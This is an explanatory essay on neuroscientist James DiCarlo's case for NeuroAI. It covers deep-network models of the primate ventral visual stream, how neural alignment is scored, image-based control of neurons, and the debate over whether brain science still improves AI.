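# James DiCarlo's case for NeuroAI and reverse-engineering intelligence

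## What DiCarlo means by understanding intelligence

James DiCarlo is a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how humans and monkeys recognise objects by sight. He works in NeuroAI, which uses neuroscience and AI to advance each other. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, he earned a PhD in biomedical engineering and an MD from Johns Hopkins in 1998, trained in primate visual neurophysiology at Baylor College of Medicine, and joined MIT in 2002. He headed MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences from 2012 to 2021, according to Stony Brook University. Since 2021 he has directed the Quest for Intelligence, a campus-wide programme that MIT launched in 2018 to find out how brains produce intelligence and how machines might reproduce it. It became the MIT Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence in 2025 after a large gift.

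DiCarlo argues that the way to understand natural intelligence is to build working models of the brain, and he often adds that the same work will produce better AI. In a 2018 abstract, *Reverse engineering human visual intelligence*, he predicted that the correct models would both "encapsulate our understanding of complex brain systems" and form the basis of the next generation of computing.

The claim about technology and the claim about brain science could each be true without the other. If engineers kept improving AI with more data and bigger computers, and never borrowed from neuroscience, the claim about technology would look weak, but a good model of the visual cortex could still explain vision. If a design copied from brain anatomy made cameras better at spotting pedestrians, but the brain turned out to use that anatomy for something else, the design would improve AI without advancing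 brain science. DiCarlo puts the science first. "Fundamentally, we're not an AI effort," he told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences in January 2026, though he listed useful tools for AI among the results he expects.

### From machine to explanation

In his MIT talk *What would it mean to understand intelligence?*, DiCarlo (2022) argued for the scientific claim. He started from Francis Crick's "astonishing hypothesis" that a person's joys, memories and sense of free will are no more than the behaviour of a vast assembly of nerve cells and their molecules. DiCarlo treated this as his field's working assumption and spent little time defending it. If it holds, minds are products of a machine, and scientists can hope to understand that machine in engineering terms.

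DiCarlo judges whether scientists understand intelligence by a test from the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." He adds a medical version, that people do not yet understand a thing if they can neither repair it nor say what limits the repair. He argued that the science of 2022 failed both tests. Voice assistants were frustrating, robots did not help in kitchens or care for relatives, and brain science could do far less about psychiatric disorders and learning difficulties than it could if scientists understood intelligence.

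The words about limits matter because people can understand things they can't build. Astronomers can't build a star, but we still say they understand stars because they can explain what prevents them from building one.

The weakest step is probably the middle one, from "the mind is the product of a machine" to "people can understand it in engineering terms". In GV's podcast interview *MIT's James DiCarlo on Reverse-Engineering Human Sight with AI* (2023), DiCarlo argued that whatever the brain achieves is "not magic", so some machine could emulate it, and finding that machine is a question of when. That shows there is a machine to find, but not that a person could understand a description of it. A working machine might have no useful description shorter than its full wiring list.

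DiCarlo compares an understandable account of intelligence to the explanation of a phone app. Although an app is just the behaviour of a great many transistors, engineers explain it through several levels between the transistors and the screen. DiCarlo lists these levels in slides for a National Academies session on AI and neuroscience. Transistors form logic circuits, which form processors and memory. A kernel, the core of the operating system, manages that hardware. Algorithms run on top of the kernel, the application uses the algorithms, and the user sees an interface. His levels for the brain run from neurons and synapses through neuronal circuits, brain regions, and states and algorithms to behaviour and cognition. For DiCarlo, an explanation must link each level to the next, so that researchers can make a definite prediction about how a change in a circuit will affect behaviour. He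 doesn't ask them to get every level right from the start.

The brain's levels may be much less separate than a phone's. Engineers designed the phone so that a programmer can ignore the transistors, whereas the brain evolved without that requirement. Even where levels are cleanly separated, they are hard to identify from outside. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscientists' data-analysis methods to a classic microprocessor, which people understand at every level. The methods found structure in the data but did not recover the chip's hierarchy of processing. This counts against the hope that more recordings will be enough to produce an explanation. DiCarlo shares this doubt. One of his lessons in 2022 was to build whole candidate machines and test them rather than wait for bottom-up findings to fit together.

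### Whether building is enough

Taken literally, Feynman's test can show that understanding is missing, but not that it is present. In April 2026 the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, the MIT-based centre that DiCarlo co-directed, featured an item about the paradox that AI models speak, write and reason, "but we don't really know why" they work so well. In 2022 DiCarlo had cited disappointing assistants as part of his evidence that we don't understand intelligence. Better AI has weakened that part of his evidence without providing the missing understanding.

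DiCarlo told GV that when he presented a model that lined up well with recordings from the visual system, colleagues would object, "that's not an understanding". He called this something of a crisis and concluded that he had to show people what such a model is good for. In the same interview, he said science aims to explain existing data, predict new data, and control the system, for instance by fixing it when it breaks. His defence of the models relies on prediction and control. After his laboratory used a model to design images that drove chosen neurons in animals' brains, he said in MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful".

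That reply substitutes usefulness for understanding, and DiCarlo more or less accepts this. He told GV that a digital copy of the visual system could guide treatment even if it never gave the feeling of understanding that Newton's mechanics does. He cited the philosopher Michael Strevens, whose book *The Knowledge Machine* credits scientific progress to the unglamorous work of fitting models to data. On this view, the role of beautiful theories is to motivate scientists to do that work.

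The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta disagrees about how much understanding the fitting gives. In a 2020 episode of the Brain Inspired podcast, *BI 072 Mazviita Chirimuuta*, she defended a "non-factive" account of understanding, on which a simplified picture can give understanding without being strictly true. It follows that the best predictive models may give less understanding than cruder ones.

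Experimenters also can't determine how the brain computes from a model's predictive accuracy alone. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Hou and colleagues (2026) built models that predict how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to video. Some of the models predicted equally well but represented orientation, contrast and motion in very different ways, and only some matched the geometry of activity in real groups of neurons.

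This weakens DiCarlo's position less than it first appears to, because he wants machine-executable models, which run on a computer and give a definite prediction for any input, such as an image. If two such models predict equally well on one set of videos but work differently inside, a researcher can search for an input on which they disagree and then show it to the animal. A theory stated in words rarely allows this kind of test. DiCarlo's lecture abstract for Stony Brook University's *AI-derived Mechanisms of Human Vision* (2026) also describes these models as "fully observable", meaning that a scientist can read every unit, which nobody can do with a living brain. Building a model isn't the same as understanding intelligence, but it gives researchers something they can examine, test and prove wrong.

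### Deep neural networks and the ventral visual stream

The models DiCarlo has in mind are deep neural networks, programs with many layers of simple units whose connection strengths come from training. Each unit does a small sum. It multiplies every input *u* by a weight *w*, adds the products, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

r = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, output = the larger of r and 0

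A unit with inputs 2, 1 and 3 and weights 0.5, −1 and 0.4 computes the sum 1 − 1 + 1.2 = 1.2, so it outputs 1.2. If the last weight were −0.4, the sum would be 1 − 1 − 1.2 = −1.2 and the unit would output 0. This cut-off at zero loosely imitates a neuron, which can stop firing but can't fire at a negative rate. It also makes depth useful, because without it a hundred layers of weighted sums would be equivalent to one weighted sum.

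In the convolutional networks that DiCarlo's group has used most, each unit takes input only from a small patch of the layer below. The same weights repeat across the whole image, so a pattern of weights that detects vertical edges in one corner detects them everywhere. During training, the researchers show the network labelled images (more than a million in the work MIT News described), and a procedure adjusts the weights until the network classifies the objects well. Engineers struggle to explain the finished network in large part because no one chose its weights individually.

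The biological counterpart is the ventral visual stream, the chain of primate brain areas that supports object recognition. It runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape* recounts that neurons in V1 respond to simple line segments at particular orientations, while those near the end of the stream respond to whole objects or faces. According to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, activity in IT is selective for an object's identity and tolerates changes in its position, size, pose and background. Convolutional networks have a similar layered structure because they draw on an idea about the brain. The neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel proposed that the brain combines edges into wholes, and around 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built that idea into the neocognitron,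 an ancestor of today's convolutional networks.

DiCarlo's models cover a narrow part of vision called core object recognition, which is what a primate extracts from a single glance of about 200 milliseconds, within the central 10 degrees of vision, before the eyes move. Most of the neural data come from macaques. *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition* (2023) justifies this choice partly by arguing that a stand-in species must match human perception on quantitative tests and also permit fine-grained recordings and interventions in brain circuits. In his 2021 lecture slides, *A Quest to understand the neural mechanisms of human visual intelligence*, DiCarlo compared people and rhesus monkeys on 276 recognition tasks and treated the two species as roughly equal. The comparison is good support for using monkeys to study recognition at a glance, but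 not for using them to study language. DiCarlo grants that the first 200 milliseconds of vision are "certainly not all of human intelligence".

### How much biology an explanation needs

DiCarlo argues that approximate neurons suffice, even though the units in these networks lack the branching dendrites and ion channels of real neurons. In his 2022 talk, he drew the lesson from vision research that scientists can make real progress on intelligence without perfectly understanding the brain's components. The phone comparison supports his point, since a software engineer can treat a transistor as a switch and ignore the physics inside it.

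It is hard to know which details of the brain a model can leave out. Early models sent signals only forward from the image, although anatomists had long known that the brain also has feedback connections. DiCarlo defended this to GV as a starting point because the brain's visual areas become active nearly in sequence when an image appears, as if the forward flow dominates. Four years before that interview, his own laboratory had found that feedback helps the primate brain recognise difficult images, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. The forward-only approximation was too crude for those images, though it was good enough for easy ones.

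Some vision scientists want models to include more biology from the start. The speaker in CBMM's *Aligning deep networks with human vision will require novel neural architectures* finds it difficult to match the parts of a transformer, the design behind current language models, to neural circuits, and instead builds networks with feedback like the cortex's. Experiments can settle which biological details matter case by case, and the answer will also depend on what the model is for. A unit that computes a weighted sum may be enough to predict which object a monkey reports seeing, but it can't predict what a drug will do because it contains no molecules for the drug to act on. DiCarlo told GV that he eventually wants models that include molecules for this kind of purpose.

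### Reverse engineering and the loop

Reverse engineering means using measurements of a working system, here the brain, to build a model of how it works. Forward engineering means building a system to do a task without consulting how the brain does it. A third approach is to copy a brain cell by cell. The company inait advertises "biologically accurate, digital copies of real brains" in the description of the GOTO Copenhagen talk *From Neural Networks to Digital Brains*. A faithful copy might behave correctly and still be as hard to explain as the original, whereas a reverse engineer tries to find out which details a model can omit.

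The GV interviewers raised the usual objection by asking DiCarlo whether planes, which fly, have taught anyone much about birds. He replied that a 747 flies very well, but a vet who knows only 747s can't treat an injured bird. This is a good answer for the scientific claim, because medicine and education need a model of the actual brain. But he also concedes some of the claim about better AI, since he acknowledged that the goals of AI don't have to include modelling human brains.

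In practice, DiCarlo uses forward engineering as part of reverse engineering. In his 2018 abstract, he assigns brain and cognitive scientists to supply hypotheses and data, and engineers to turn the hypotheses into running systems that predict data. He needs the engineers because existing measurements leave most of a network's weights undetermined. Training the network on a recognition task sets those weights, as in his laboratory's vision models of 2013–14, and researchers then compare the trained network with the brain.

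DiCarlo calls the repeated cycle a "virtuous loop". In a 2019 lecture abstract for MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, he said that respectable models lead to new experiments on the ventral stream, which lead to still better models, with better applications along the way. Measurements rule out some models, and the remaining ones lead researchers to experiments they would not otherwise have thought to run. The work on feedback completed this cycle once. One-way networks failed on images that primates handled easily, the laboratory looked for the reason in the brain, and networks with added feedback circuitry then performed better. Another project contributed to engineering more directly. MIT News reported that DiCarlo and his collaborators built a computer vision model using recordings from monkey IT.

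This loop requires modellers and experimenters to work together, but Kohitij Kar, a co-author of the neuron-control study, told MIT News in 2019 that they commonly work apart, and that models are tested very little as a result. Networks that recognised objects more accurately had also tended to match the brain better, so in his 2021 slides DiCarlo asked whether brain science could "just wait for engineers to build even more accurate models". He reported that no network yet passed all of his group's brain and behavioural tests, and that his laboratory was using the failures to design the next networks.

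## Building models to explain the brain

DiCarlo's standard example of a working brain model comes from his own laboratory. Anatomists had spent decades mapping the connections between a monkey's visual areas. Simple edge-detector models described V1 neurons fairly well, but models of V4 and IT did badly. In his 2024 slides, DiCarlo describes the field before about 2013 as "stuck". His group made progress by first building a good recogniser and then comparing it with the brain.

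### Recognition first, neurons second

For *Hierarchical Modular Optimization of Convolutional Networks Achieves Representations Similar to Macaque IT*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues made 4,500 computer-generated pictures of 36 everyday objects against natural backgrounds. A program tried many network designs, scored each on how often it named the object correctly, and combined designs that made different mistakes so that they could offset each other's errors. This method was cruder than the training later networks received, because the program adjusted the design (the number of layers, the thresholds, how large a patch each unit sees) but drew the individual weights at random within limits. The final network had four layers and 1,250 output units.

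In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) then compared the network with the brain. They showed two macaques 5,760 images for a tenth of a second each while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. The images contained animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables in varied positions, sizes and poses. None of these objects or backgrounds had appeared in the search, and the network had been built without brain recordings.

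The network's top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, meaning the variation in a site's responses across images that recurs when the animal sees the same images again. The best earlier model predicted 26%. For V4, the third layer predicted the most, 51.7%, while the top layer predicted only 33%. The order of the layers therefore roughly matched the order of the brain areas, though nobody had built that order into the network. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports the same ordering in another network, with earlier layers fitting V4 better and later ones fitting IT better.

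Because IT neurons respond partly to object category, the team checked whether any good recogniser would pass this test. They constructed a hypothetical observer with perfect knowledge of every object's category. It explained only about 15% of the variance in IT, so the network had captured a good deal about the neurons beyond their response to category.

Yamins and colleagues concluded that evolution and development selected IT for recognising objects. A separate batch of several thousand simpler networks gave some support for this, as those chosen for recognising objects predicted IT as well as those chosen directly for predicting it. But later researchers have also had success with networks that learned from images without labels, so recognition may not be the only goal that produces IT-like units. In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*,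 Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) extend the approach to learning by applying it to the changes in IT after object training.

### How researchers calculate neural alignment

Neural alignment is the accuracy with which a model's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity on images not used to fit the prediction. No unit in the network is the counterpart of any particular neuron, so researchers build a stand-in for each neuron from a weighted mixture of units:

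predicted response to an image = b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₖfₖ

Here the *f*s are the activities of the model's units when it receives the image, and linear regression chooses the *a*s and *b* to fit the neuron's recorded responses. The network stays fixed. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, describe a common version of the procedure. They fit the mixture on 90% of the images, predict the neuron's responses to the remaining 10%, correlate the predictions with the recordings, and repeat this ten times with different splits.

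The last step corrects for noise. A neuron never responds in quite the same way twice, even to the same image, and no model should lose marks for failing to predict random variation. To measure the neuron's reliability, researchers can correlate its average responses across two separate sets of repeats. Because the recording is noisy and the model isn't, even a perfect model could correlate with the recording only up to the square root of the reliability. They therefore divide by that limit:

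corrected correlation = raw correlation ÷ √reliability

In a made-up example, a neuron has a reliability of 0.64, and a model's predictions correlate with its responses at 0.48. The highest correlation a model could reach is √0.64 = 0.8, so the corrected correlation is 0.48 ÷ 0.8 = 0.60. The model therefore accounts for 0.60², or 36%, of the explainable variance. Without the correction, it accounts for 0.48², or about 23%, of all the variance. It matters which measure a paper reports, because a correlation of 0.60 sounds much better than 36% of the explainable variance, though both describe the same result.

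Brain-Score, a public platform that began in DiCarlo's laboratory, runs tests of this kind on any model researchers submit, using data from dozens of experiments. It also scores behaviour, for instance by checking whether a model confuses the same objects that primates do.

### Whether more capable AI makes a better brain model

DiCarlo draws a general rule from the vision work. According to the National Academies' *The Bidirectionality of Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he told a workshop that March that the strategy carries over to hearing and language, and that in each field "more capable AI systems" turn out to be better models of the brain. His slides plot many AI systems by how well they do a task and how well they predict brain activity. The correlation between the two is 0.92 for vision, 0.87 for hearing and 0.56 for language. (Yamins and colleagues' own figure for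 vision was 0.87. The slide also draws on a 2018 paper.)

A correlation of 0.92 across systems means that the systems better at recognition were nearly always better at predicting neural responses, not that any system predicts 92% of what neurons do. If three networks explained 1%, 2% and 3% of the variance, and their recognition scores rose in equal steps, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but all three would be very poor models of the brain. In the 2014 work, the correlation across models was 0.87, but the best model explained a little under half of the explainable variance in IT.

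In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues raise a further problem with the language evidence. The 2021 paper behind DiCarlo's language plot reported that some language models predict nearly 100% of the explainable variance in brain responses to sentences. Bowers and colleagues point out that in three of the paper's four datasets, the explainable variance was only 4–10% of the total. The models also predicted activity outside the brain's language areas, sometimes better than inside them. Noise correction is legitimate, but when so little of the signal is repeatable, a nearly perfect score is weak evidence about how the brain processes language.

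Among newer vision networks, higher accuracy no longer brings better alignment with the brain. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) compared the IT alignment of models on Brain-Score with their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. The best alignment scores rose with accuracy until about 70%, where models explained roughly half of the neural variance, and then fell. They found the same reversal when they tested hundreds of networks on recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of a scene. EVA-02, a 2023 network that classifies ImageNet pictures better than people do, was no better aligned with IT than a small network from 2019.

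A comparison of ready-made networks can't show what caused the decline, because they differ in so many ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf avoided this by training more than 600 models themselves under controlled conditions. Schrimpf has worked closely with DiCarlo on Brain-Score, so this isn't a hostile test. They fitted curves to show how alignment changes with C, the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations:

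neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

As C grows, the last term in each line shrinks towards zero, so neural alignment levels off at 0.48 on a scale where 1 is the best score the data allow. (This score uses correlations, so its resemblance to the 48.5% of 2014 is a coincidence.) Behavioural alignment keeps rising towards 1, but with an exponent of 0.06, halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation.

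At the workshop, DiCarlo said that an AI tool can supply good hypotheses about the brain if it has similar abilities and makes the same pattern of mistakes. But in these experiments, the networks' mistakes kept getting more like a primate's after their units had stopped getting more like neurons. This is awkward for DiCarlo because it suggests that matching behaviour is not very strong evidence for a shared mechanism.

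Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, used a different measure and found that more accurate networks agreed less with monkeys' brains. For each pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, they calculated how strongly the activity in a network or a monkey's brain favoured one category over the other for every image. They then measured agreement by correlating these values across images. Agreement between two monkeys was about 0.57. Agreement between the 43 networks and the monkeys averaged 0.29, and it fell as network accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.70). The monkey-to-monkey figure comes from a single pair of animals, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but that doesn't affect the downward trend among the networks.

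DiCarlo's rule describes the networks of the 2010s well but fails for the most accurate vision networks built since. Commentators in a 2023 journal exchange, before his 2024 talk, had already noted that networks with better recognition were doing worse on Brain-Score. But deep networks could still work as brain models. Linsley and colleagues asked people to mark the parts of images that mattered for recognising an object, then trained networks to rely on the same parts, and alignment with IT improved. If that approach holds up, brain scientists will have to shape the networks themselves rather than adopt whatever the AI industry builds next.

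### Whether the scores can tell models apart

The low ceiling matters more because the rankings below it are not very informative. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) tested how well 47 vision models predicted brain scans of ten people watching short videos. Models with different designs, training data and goals scored about equally well. In most visual areas, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as accurately as another person's brain activity did. That bar is fairly low because one person's scan is noisy, and the average of several people's scans sets a much higher one. Still, the ambiguity that Lima and colleagues found in models of the mouse cortex also affects models of human vision.

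The team then added a harder requirement: a model of V1 should also reproduce how well V1 activity predicts activity in other visual areas. V1 predicts some areas well and others poorly, and this pattern is much the same from person to person. Every model fell short of the human standard, and some of the top-scoring models did especially badly. A network whose units predict V1 and much later visual areas equally well may be an excellent tool for predicting brain activity but a poor explanation of V1.

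Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, found that in some cases a trained network and an untrained one with random weights predicted activity in early and intermediate visual areas about equally well, while capturing different parts of the brain's response. The fitting step helps explain this, because a regression that can mix many units will often find some combination that tracks a neuron's activity, whatever those units originally computed. Both papers used scans, which pool the activity of huge numbers of neurons, so the problem may be milder with electrode recordings. Still, alignment scores now seem more useful for ruling out bad models than for choosing among good ones.

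### From predicting neurons to controlling them

Controlling neurons is a harder test of a model. With a machine-executable model, a computer can alter an image step by step until the model predicts the response the researchers want. They then show the image to the animal and check whether its neurons respond as predicted. Pouya Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo did this in a 2019 study in *Science*. In a lecture abstract that December for MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, DiCarlo called the ability to design images that control neurons deep in the brain a "new superpower".

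The test is harder because it can separate features that normally occur together. Suppose a neuron responds to an object's shape, but the model tracks its texture. In ordinary photographs, furry textures come with animal shapes, so the model predicts the neuron's response well for the wrong reason. When the computer designs an image to suit the model, it will exaggerate the texture, and the neuron probably won't respond as predicted. A successful test is therefore good evidence that the model has identified what drives the neuron. It's weaker evidence about the circuitry, since two networks with different wiring could produce equally effective images.

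DiCarlo's laboratory has also found that changes to an image too slight for a person to notice can greatly alter the response of an IT neuron. His slides illustrate this with a neuron that responds most strongly to dogs.

He then goes much further, asking in the slides whether this kind of control could benefit human health and pointing from the visual system to the limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion. At the 2024 workshop he speculated that images designed with a model's help might one day be useful for anxiety and mood. He is more careful in the abstract for his March 2026 lecture at Stony Brook University, which describes designing patterns of light that, when added to what an animal already sees, shift a population of IT neurons into a chosen pattern of activity. There he asks whether such models "might support" beneficial brain modulation and doesn't mention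 mood.

The proposal is unproven and goes several steps beyond the monkey experiments. Changing activity in IT would have to predictably change activity in emotional areas, that change would have to alter how a person feels, and the feeling would have to outlast the picture. The models would also have to work for human patients, whose IT neurons doctors can't routinely record. The first step seems plausible, since pictures can affect people's moods, but that doesn't show that a barely visible pattern would work better than a pleasant photograph or existing treatments. DiCarlo also has a declared interest as a co-inventor on a US patent titled *Software and Methods for Controlling Neural Responses in Deep Brain Regions*.

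### The dispute with Bowers

Control makes a model useful, but the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol doubts that work of this kind has explained much about human vision. In the article that opened the exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, he and his co-authors object to studies that score a model on a large set of images without manipulating anything. A network that relies on texture can predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape, because the two go together in photographs, and even a perfect score wouldn't show how the network made its predictions. To find out, an experimenter has to change one thing, such as the shape, while holding the rest constant. Bowers and his colleagues argue that deep networks usually fail such tests, and that their predictions get much worse when the test images differ in kind from those used for fitting.

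In *Let's move forward* (2023), DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues replied that the critics disputed the leading models "without producing alternatives". They objected to building a separate model for each visual phenomenon, and argued that the field needs both models that can take in any image and a shared public way to compare them. They also said Brain-Score was adding new tests, including one from a controlled experiment by Nicholas Baker and James Elder on whether people and networks use the arrangement of an object's parts.

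In their answer, Bowers and colleagues complain that DiCarlo's group never addressed the problem of misleading correlations. They deny opposing public comparison, and say they are building their own public test suite, MindSet, from controlled psychological experiments. They name several alternatives, including JIM, a 1992 network that recognises simple line drawings from their parts and the relations between those parts. JIM can't process photographs, an ability they call "a perk, not a barrier to entry", but it reproduces human sensitivity to how parts fit together, which they say current deep networks don't.

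Bowers has the stronger argument about what a high score proves. The 2026 findings on brain scans support him, and one of their authors, Matthias Bethge, had signed DiCarlo's reply. But DiCarlo is more convincing about what a model must be able to do, since no one can use JIM to design an image that drives a chosen neuron, or find out whether JIM would fail on a street scene. DiCarlo's control experiments also partly meet Bowers's demand, because they change the image rather than just observing. However, a computer-optimised image may differ from the original in thousands of ways, so when a neuron responds, the experimenter still doesn't know which difference mattered.

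The two sides even disagree about the experiment that both now accept as a fair test. Baker and Elder reported that people rely heavily on the arrangement of parts and that the networks they tried, including one designed to resemble the ventral stream, did not. DiCarlo and colleagues said that some models on Brain-Score match the human data to within its noise. Bowers and colleagues welcomed the test but objected to including it in an overall ranking, because an average score could hide whether rearranging the parts affects a model the way it affects a person.

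## Whether brain science leads to better AI

DiCarlo made his main argument that brain science improves AI in a February 2018 essay for *Wired*, which MIT's School of Science republished as *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain*. He began by noting that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, while IBM's Watson, which could beat people at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, ran on 20,000. Yet no machine, including Watson, he wrote, could navigate new situations, infer what others believe, communicate in language, write poetry and music to express its feelings, or create the mathematics behind bridges and medicines.

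His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Brains do things that no machine can do, and they do them on very little power.
2. Deep learning took off in 2012 because researchers combined brain science with engineering, after each had failed alone.
3. Many algorithms might explain any one ability, so engineers working alone are looking for a needle in a haystack. Measurements of the brain narrow the search.
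4. Therefore reverse engineering should reach "real AI" sooner than forward engineering.

DiCarlo presented the conclusion as a race to see whether reverse engineering would "continue to provide a faster and safer route to real AI". By writing "continue", he assumed that reverse engineering was already ahead, so the conclusion depends heavily on the second premise. He also compared intelligence to a skyscraper, with logical reasoning on the upper floors and everyday abilities such as recognising a face in the foundations. He wrote that deep learning came from understanding just one of those foundation layers, and he predicted from that one success that understanding the others would also advance AI.

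The third premise is more useful to a scientist than to an engineer. If many algorithms can recognise a face, a scientist must find the one the brain uses, while an engineer can use any that works. Brain data help the engineer only if working algorithms are rare, or if the brain's algorithm is better than those engineers would find first. DiCarlo's first premise was meant to show that the brain's algorithm is better, so his argument weakens as machines acquire the abilities on his list.

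### What made 2012 work

The 2012 breakthrough was AlexNet, a convolutional network that won a contest in classifying ImageNet photographs by a wide margin. Its layered design went back to the neocognitron, then about thirty years old, but the fast graphics chips and huge collection of labelled images used to train it were much newer. DiCarlo acknowledges this in his essay, writing that the approach took off once hardware could train such networks on millions of images.

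Neuroscience contributed more than the layout. In a panel discussion recorded by CBMM (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, described its influence on two methods that AlexNet used. Two researchers had told him that a unit with a cut-off at zero modeled a neuron better than the smooth curve then in use, and it also worked better. Dropout, a training method that switches off units at random, came from thinking about neurons that sometimes fail to fire.

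But DiCarlo goes further in his essay, claiming that researchers built networks whose responses resembled those measured in the brain. AlexNet's creators didn't fit it to brain recordings. DiCarlo's laboratory compared a network with recordings in 2014, but it had built that network without them. Although this history is good evidence that old, general facts about the brain can help engineers, it only weakly supports the idea that new measurements will.

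Even the convolutional layout may have mattered mainly because data and computing power were scarce. Vision transformers, such as EVA-02, don't use it, yet they later matched convolutional networks once engineers trained them on enough images.

### The 2023 NeuroAI paper

DiCarlo later signed a much broader version of the argument, *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), with 26 others, including the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and Sean Escola of Columbia University were equal lead contributors. In the preprint, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) credit Zador with the idea and the first draft, and list DiCarlo among those who gave additional guidance and edits.

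Zador and colleagues argue that most of the work of building general AI lies in matching what animals can do, and that the remaining step to human-level intelligence is much smaller. When they wrote, computers could beat anyone at chess, but engineers had yet to build an effective robot that could fetch the chess set from a shelf, set it up and move the pieces. No machine could build a nest, forage for berries or care for young. Zador and colleagues attribute this gap to evolution. Animals have been refining their sensorimotor skills, which use the senses to guide movement, for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. They quote the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that abstract thought works only because those older skills support it. If they are right, neuroscience would be well placed to help, because it has far more detailed data on mice,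 rats and monkeys than on people.

They think engineers could learn from animals about control, flexibility and efficiency. An animal's brain may plan a new movement slowly at first, then hand it over to a fast, reflex-like system. Animals also cope with situations they have never met, whereas a self-driving car might swerve to avoid an empty plastic bag because it can't recognize what the bag is. Brains save energy because their neurons are mostly silent. A typical neuron in the cortex may fire less than once a second.

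To measure progress, the paper proposes an "embodied Turing test". In Turing's original test, a machine passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. In the embodied version, an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour can't be told apart from the living animal's. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. In 2023 no AI system was close to passing.

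This is a good test of whether scientists have reproduced an animal, but it is an odd way to judge whether engineers have built something useful, because a machine that built better dams than any beaver would fail it.

The roadmap in Zador and colleagues' preprint roughly follows evolution. Researchers would start with simple animals such as worms and flies, then move on to fish, rodents and primates. The first skills would be moving towards food and away from threats. Later ones would include combining sight with smell, returning to remembered places and weighing rewards against dangers. Most of this would happen in physics simulators, using virtual bodies with realistic muscles and tendons. Engineers would then adapt the successful virtual animals to robots.

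DiCarlo and his coauthors ask for funding to train researchers in both neuroscience and AI, build a shared computing platform comparable to a particle accelerator, and do basic research on how the brain computes. They also suggest that a shortage of such researchers may explain the decades between Hubel and Wiesel's discovery and the success of convolutional networks. Limited hardware seems a better explanation, since engineers were already building these networks in the 1980s.

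DiCarlo's lectures instead centre on the first 200 milliseconds of vision, when the animal doesn't need to act on what it sees. A model that predicted every neuron in IT during that time still couldn't pick up an apple. DiCarlo starts with one well-measured ability and hopes the method will extend to others, while the 2023 paper starts with whole animals acting in the world.

The paper's weakest step is probably the one from evolution to engineering, because how long an ability took to evolve may not match how hard it is to build. Hinton told the CBMM panel that he once asked the psychologist Steven Pinker whether fully understanding a rat would get us more than halfway to understanding human intelligence. Hinton thought most biologists would say it would get us most of the way, but Pinker said much less than halfway.

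### Whether AI still needs the brain

For fifty years Hinton had thought that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but in October 2023 he told CBMM's audience, "I no longer really believe that." Engineers can make many identical copies of a digital network, and he thought such networks pack more knowledge into fewer connections than brains do. He suspected that they are a better form of intelligence, one that couldn't have evolved because it uses too much energy.

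DiCarlo also rejected the common argument that people learn from far fewer examples than machines. In his view, researchers had been comparing an MIT undergraduate with an untrained network. He argued that the difference is much smaller when they give a new task to the undergraduate and to a large language model that has already been trained extensively.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has a PhD in neuroscience and credited the field with a "soup of ideas" behind AI. But he said that cutting-edge AI now relied heavily on engineering and was diverging from the brain, and that neuroscience's influence had perhaps peaked. He compared the internet to the coal and oil that fuelled the Industrial Revolution. Researchers had expected to need simulated worlds or robot bodies to teach machines abstract concepts, but a vast store of human writing turned out to be another way. Ilya Sutskever,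 then OpenAI's chief scientist, thought neuroscience might still offer one, two or three big ideas, but that it takes great skill to tell them from the brain's incidental details.

These are the opinions of people who had built the systems being discussed, and none of them had run an experiment to settle the question. Hinton still expected "fast weights", an idea from the brain, to be useful. These are temporary changes in connection strength that hold recent information, and he said that today's hardware makes them impractical.

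The National Academies report that Ankit Patel, a neuroscientist at Baylor College of Medicine, told the March 2024 workshop that engineers no longer need insights from neuroscience experiments to build powerful AI, only more data and processing power. He relied on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that building human knowledge into AI tends to hold it back in the long run. Patel wanted reviewers to be sceptical of grant proposals that promise to advance AI, and to set a higher bar for them.

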